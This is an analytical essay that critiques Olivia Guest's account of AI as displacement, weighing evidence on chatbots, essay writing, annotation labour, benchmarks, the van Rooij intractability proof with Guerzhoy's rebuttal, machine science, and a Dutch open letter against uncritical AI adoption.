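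The first half of the dilemma does not follow. The defence of video games was about what players go on to do to other people. It never implied that games leave players unmoved, and people buy horror games to be frightened. Readers cry over characters they know to be invented. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, an early chatbot, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. De Freitas and colleagues traced much of the relief from loneliness to *feeling* heard, and people can presumably feel heard without believing that software understands them. A trial could test this directly by recording what users believe about the chatbot's mind and then comparing how much they benefit.

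The argument would also rule out most of the harm that worries Guest. If knowing that a chatbot is not a person blocked its benefits, that knowledge should block attachment too.

Guest could instead argue more narrowly that a chatbot may relieve loneliness without providing companionship. A friend is someone to whom one matters, and if a chatbot has no mind, nobody matters to it, however comforting its replies. The second half of the dilemma also deserves more attention than the first, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of use shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. A user who knows at first that the chatbot is a program may become less sure.

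### "Worse" than the human

Guest lists all three technologies as "worse" under human equivalence. For short, conventional pieces of writing, this is no longer true of the text itself. In Contractor and Reyes's study, graders scored essays by students with access to GPT-4o 0.34 standard deviations higher than essays by students without AI. Newer models had far surpassed GPT-4o by late 2026. Lira and colleagues compared their tool with 49 professional editors who averaged 25 years' experience. The tool's revisions of the same letters scored 1.66 standard deviations higher on the five principles, and independent raters were considerably more inclined to interview the applicants based on the tool's versions.

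Guest could answer that a teacher sets an essay on carbon capture to make the student think, and that an essay the student did not write fails to do this, however good it is. That is right, but it makes the model's essay the wrong *kind* of thing, for which "no", the usual entry for displacement, would be more accurate than "worse". The answer also depends on the text's purpose, since a shopkeeper who needs a product description does want the text itself.

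Companionship is the strongest case for "worse". Unlike most friends, a chatbot is available at any hour and never gets bored. But it cannot visit its user in hospital, and it never needs the user's help, so the user misses the part of friendship that involves helping someone else.

### The people behind the answers

Guest's sources on hidden labour include Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in *Time* on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. The workers were employed by the outsourcing company Sama and took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic text.

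By 2025 part of the industry had moved towards specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Other firms recruited doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers, often for much higher pay. "Sweatshop workers" describes only some of these people. But the specialists are just as invisible to users, so the change affects Guest's claim about exploitation more than the claim that workers are hidden.

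These people work on a model before its release or between versions. Guest goes further and writes that workers may be polishing a chatbot's answers "in real-time or the recent past". Polishing done in the recent past is common, but people don't polish an ordinary chatbot's answers in real time, because a computer generates each reply from the trained model. The number of messages alone rules out a person behind each answer. Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's users at over 900 million a week, and if each sent one message, that would be about 1,500 every second.

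Companies do sometimes fake automation, which makes their product a Mechanical Turk in the full sense. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had completed purchases that he told investors were automated.

An LLM depends on people differently from the chess automaton, which stops as soon as the player leaves the cabinet. A trained model would keep answering questions even if every annotator stopped work, much as a book stays readable after its author has died. This does not weaken the annotators' claim to fair pay and credit, but it does mean that Guest's talk of a *literal* ghost in the machine does not fit LLMs.

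### Two users and eight rows

Suppose that one student has an LLM write an essay and hands it in, while another writer finishes a draft and asks the same LLM to criticise it. On the evidence so far, the rows might look like this:

| | Student who has the essay written | Writer who asks for criticism |
|---|---|---|
| a) Label | displacement | mostly enhancement |
| b) Valence | harmful | beneficial, if the criticism is sound |
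| c) Effect on cognition | misses the practice | may learn to revise |
| d) Labour obfuscation | high | high |
| e) Human equivalence | good text, but no thinking by the student | sometimes close to a teacher's comments |
| f) Human-in-the-loop | annotators, programmers, authors of the training text | the same people |
| g) Human input | a short prompt | a whole draft, and a decision on each comment |
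| h) Desired output | an essay the student may be unable to judge | comments the writer can check against the draft |

Some evidence supports the writer's column. Walker and colleagues report a trial in German secondary schools in which feedback from AI and from teachers led to similar revisions and later writing. In *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students received comments from both AI and classmates, and one said, "Revision was just editing; now I see it as critical reconstruction." Students' accounts of their own progress are weak evidence, but they at least show someone contributing more than a prompt. Some writers also take precautions. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) describes students who relied on AI while exploring a subject, then used it less and less as the writing advanced. One writer interviewed was determined not to lose the ability to write well.

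The effect of these tools also depends on the user's experience, as it does with the calculator. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that AI's effects on children can vary with their age and the skill they are developing.

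Guest's method should be able to capture such differences, because it classifies relationships rather than devices. It misses them here because Guest compares the LLM with "essay writing" and pictures a user who types a prompt and copies the result, which describes the student but not the writer. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) make a better distinction in *AI as Part of Self*, where they identify the danger as "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over the judging as well as the work.

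Guest's best reply is that some features of the system are the same for every user. The writer and the student both benefit from underpaid annotation and from texts taken without their authors' knowledge. Neither can find out why the model answered as it did, and a private company controls the system they use. A calculator doesn't depend on a comparable workforce, and its maker cannot change how it adds after selling it.

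All of this is true, and it is a good reason to say that the writer's relationship is not *only* enhancement, but it does not make the relationship deskilling. In the calculator case, Guest gave the child's failure to learn more weight than three rows that supported the opposite answer. If the effect on the user's skill decides that case, Guest needs to explain why hidden labour should decide this one. Guest also allows types to overlap, so an analyst could record both enhancement for the writer and exploitation for the annotator. None of the eight rows covers corporate control, so it would need its own row, and the entry would be different for a model that people can download and run themselves.

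A single label also makes it harder to choose between tools. A school that classified every use of an LLM as "displacement" would have no reason to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, even though students who used GPT Base ended up worse at mathematics than their classmates, while those who used GPT Tutor ended up about as good.

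## Benchmarks, human-likeness and the limits of automation

Guest ends the paper with four demands, one for each theme in the literature on human-centred AI. The field must:

- recognise displacement when it happens and act on it;
- accept that systems have values such as transparency only where people actively uphold them;
- "reject benchmarks as meaningful";
- stop treating correlations as a route to theoretical understanding.

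Few advocates of human-centred AI would object to acting on displacement, though Guest does not say whether that means redesigning a tool, restricting it or compensating the people it displaces. The demand about values is also reasonable. A hospital can buy software that prints a reason for every decision, but those reasons are of little use unless staff have the time to read them and the authority to override the software.

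The demands about benchmarks and correlations are more contentious. In both, Guest rejects "correlationism", the idea that a match with human data, such as a benchmark score, shows that a system is human-like, safe or otherwise suitable. Both demands grew out of Guest's earlier work on neural networks as models of the mind with Andrea Martin, of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

### From matching behaviour to matching minds

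Neuroscientists often compare the activity inside a neural network with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. When the two correlate, some conclude that the network explains how the brain sees. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out this reasoning in formal logic:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
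2. This model correlates with such data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so the problem must be in a premise. Guest and Martin reject step 1 and doubt that anyone would explicitly endorse it. Their counterexample is two clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but nobody can learn how the digital clock works by studying the clockwork one's gears.

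Scientists can accept the reverse of step 1, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But then step 3 no longer follows, and inferring it anyway is a mistake called affirming the consequent. For example, a wet street does not prove that it rained, even though rain makes streets wet, because somebody may have washed a car.

Guest and Martin also found that researchers apply step 1 only when it suits them. Changes too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who applied step 1 here would have to conclude that the network had never really matched human data, but they usually conclude that it needs different training or a different design.

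Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, quote a leading neural-network modeller who gave this warning in 2009, writing that a good fit never establishes the true explanation. They contrast this with a more recent view that understanding a phenomenon means, above all, being able to predict the data.

They are right that a match proves nothing about mechanism, but scientists rarely have proof, and a match can still be evidence. It is stronger evidence the more surprising the match would be if the mechanisms differed. The correct time on a clock's face is weak evidence of what is inside, because any working mechanism would show it. Errors are stronger evidence. A pendulum clock loses time on a mountain, where gravity is weaker, and in hot weather, which lengthens the rod, so a sealed clock that loses time in both conditions very probably contains a pendulum.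 Psychologists use people's mistakes and reaction times in much the same way.

Guest and Martin allow for this, since they want scientists to use correlations to "test, support, and improve" a model. Guest later made a stronger claim, writing that no number of high scores "can ever pile up high enough to graduate to a causal claim". Her claim holds for tests that many different mechanisms could pass, but not for every test of behaviour.

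None of this affects benchmarks that measure usefulness. Guest and Martin themselves distinguish neural networks used as scientific models from those used in engineering, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone. The phone's maker needs to know how often it lets in a stranger or locks out its owner, and a test on enough faces can measure that regardless of how the network works. If the test is poor, perhaps because it includes too few dark-skinned faces, the maker needs a better test.

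"Reject benchmarks as meaningful" is therefore too broad. It is also hard to reconcile with the demand to act on displacement, because we have to measure people's skills to know whether they are losing them. Guest's own evidence that chatbots harm learning includes exam scores.

### The case that nobody can build a human-like mind

Guest is sceptical of human-like AI, but she objects only to naive versions of computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. Computationalism supports the argument about clocks, because different algorithms can do the same job. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting a list. Many methods will do it, and brains, computers or water pipes could carry them out. Nobody can tell from the sorted list which method produced it.

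If computationalism is true, some algorithm produces human behaviour, but that does not mean anyone can find it. Guest compares the problem to guessing somebody's route to work, which is easy to follow for the person who chose it but hard for a stranger to pick out from a vast number of combinations of roads and stops. Guest can therefore accept computationalism and still write of "mathematically impossible displacements of humans". The mathematics comes from van Rooij and colleagues, who set out to prove that learning to imitate people from data is infeasible.

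Their theorem concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many samples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation has at most *n* digits. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, below a fixed size, that chooses human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists.

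They set a very low bar for success. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that people might show in situation *s*. A program that chose at random would be right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a small margin, ε(*n*):

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, so a random choice is right 0.78 per cent of the time. With situations of 100 digits and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that was right 0.79 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some probability, which may also shrink no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*.

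The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample pairs a string with a label, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, but nobody has proved it.

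Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give the method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting program on new samples. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the assumption that nothing can, so Ingenia has no fast method.

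van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. As situations approach the complexity of real life, they argue, learning needs an astronomical amount of time or data, so any system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy". Nor would it help to build language, perception and reasoning separately, because a fast way of combining them would be a fast solution to the whole problem.

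Even if all this were right, "impossible" would be the wrong word, since van Rooij and colleagues accept that making a mind is possible in principle. Few jobs would be safer if the theorem held, also, because a machine can replace workers without behaving like them. The alarm clock replaced knocker-uppers, and an LLM can replace a copywriter despite being quite unlike one.

### Guerzhoy's objection

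In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof. Ingenia's samples initially record human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could succeed on the human data and fail on these other samples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof rules out only a fast method that can learn *any* pattern of a very broad kind, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are too hard to learn.

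To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. These tasks are learnable because the data have structure. Human behaviour has structure too; chess players, for instance, follow the rules. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit the structure can succeed where a blind search would not.

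The gap also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data make it easier, but having to cope with every pattern makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

It is unclear whether van Rooij and colleagues have replied. According to Guerzhoy, they think it significant that the proof covers only patterns that a computer can sample efficiently, not every conceivable pattern. Guerzhoy answers that these still include patterns made with cryptographic functions, which are designed to be impossible to reverse, and that nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such patterns.

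van Rooij and colleagues could also develop their remark that people with pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything computable. Human data might then contain the hard patterns after all. But people who work on paper write down the intermediate steps, and Guerzhoy points out that data containing those steps may be easier to learn from.

The objection defeats the main claim, although, as Guerzhoy says, it does not prove that anyone can build a human-like mind. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, and they apply their conclusion to language on its own. A simpler reason for doubt is that an LLM predicting the next word of something a person wrote chooses from tens of thousands of options and is right far more often than chance.

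In the later *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable for every physical process, then either evolution was extremely lucky or the usual assumption about hard problems is false. This argument counts against the broader statement by van Rooij and colleagues that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable, but not against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

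### Can machines do science?

Guest also calls it an uncomfortable truth that some parts of cognition, "like the human practice of science", cannot be automated. van Rooij and colleagues had already said that explaining minds cannot be automated. They cite Rich, de Haan and colleagues. *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021) models a central task of the field, inferring from observed behaviour what processes could have produced it. The blog post *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) explains that this task is intractable even with complete and error-free observations, and that no algorithm can solve some versions of it.

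But Rich and colleagues were studying the limits of *human* scientists. If their result meant that machines could not do cognitive science, it would also mean that people could not. People manage with guesses, simplifications and partial answers, and the result does not rule out machines doing the same.

Machines already do a good deal of scientific work. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that had occupied biologists for about 50 years. Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that, in a 2020 blind test on structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, most of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.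 People had chosen the problem, built the system and spent decades determining the structures it learned from.

Scientists also have to decide what to try next. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes a laboratory robot, Adam, that did this in a study of yeast. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes encode certain enzymes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. The researchers then confirmed its conclusions by hand. People had supplied Adam with a model of yeast metabolism, and the task was narrow, so this result alone is little evidence about more open-ended research. Still, Adam designed and interpreted experiments, which is an important part of science.

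If Guest means that machines cannot do any central part of science, the claim is false. Guest may mean only that people still decide which questions are worth asking, which is largely true for now but does not show that machines cannot decide this.

A better defence of Guest's position would hold even if machines succeeded. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, not just to produce proofs. One of his examples was the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused controversy. Thurston thought that few mathematicians doubted the result, but that they also wanted to understand why it was true. If the goal is for *people*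 to understand, a machine can't do that for them, just as it can't exercise for them. It can still help them understand, as AlphaFold does when biologists use its predictions to work out how proteins do their jobs. On this view, people can hand over discovery but not their own understanding, because of what they want from science rather than because of computational complexity.

Guest makes a still broader claim about machines without a human-in-the-loop: "There *never* will be." Guest argues that only a person can decide to turn a computer off and on again, but many servers restart themselves when a timer detects a crash. Guest could reply that a person installed the timer. That reply works for any machine, though, because somebody built it or built whatever built it. Read this way, the claim follows from the wide sense of "human-in-the-loop" and the definition of AI as a relationship with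 people, so no discovery could refute it, even though it sounds like a prediction.

A real prediction would be that machines will always need people to do some of the thinking while they run. That prediction is already false for some stretches of work, since Adam got from a hypothesis to a conclusion without a person doing the thinking in between. Guest also argues that machines, unlike living things, do not sustain themselves. That is true of today's computers, which need people to supply electricity and spare parts, but it does not show that machines will always need people.

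### Critical AI literacy and the open letter

Guest and colleagues at Radboud have also turned these views into a university programme called critical AI literacy. Guest's web page *Critical AI* describes this literacy as the knowledge people need for an expert-level critical perspective, including the ability to tell "nonsense hype" from true claims in theoretical computer science. The programme also aims to return control of universities' technology to them and to protect staff and students from deskilling. Separating hype from true claims is a good standard for critics of AI as well, and the claim to have proved human-like AI infeasible does not meet it.

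On 27 June, Guest, van Rooij and 29 other academics addressed an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), to the universities of the Netherlands. They compared the AI industry to tobacco and petroleum companies, asked universities to reconsider their financial ties with it, and made five demands:

- resist the introduction of AI into university software;
- ban AI in student assignments, as universities ban essay mills;
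- stop normalising AI hype;
- protect the freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their own teaching and research;
- sustain critical thinking about AI, free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding creates.

Fifteen of the signatories and three other people also wrote a longer position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025). They argue that universities should counter the industry's marketing and safeguard expertise, academic freedom and scientific integrity.

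The open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* calls AI models "not only useless to us, but also harmful". "Useless" no longer credibly describes AI in research, but most of the letter's demands don't depend on that claim. Students' need for practice justifies banning them from submitting a chatbot's essay, but not from using a tutor that gives hints, like the one in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. The case for independence from AI companies gets stronger as the models improve, because a university that relies on a company's model for its research has more to lose if the company raises the price or withdraws the model.
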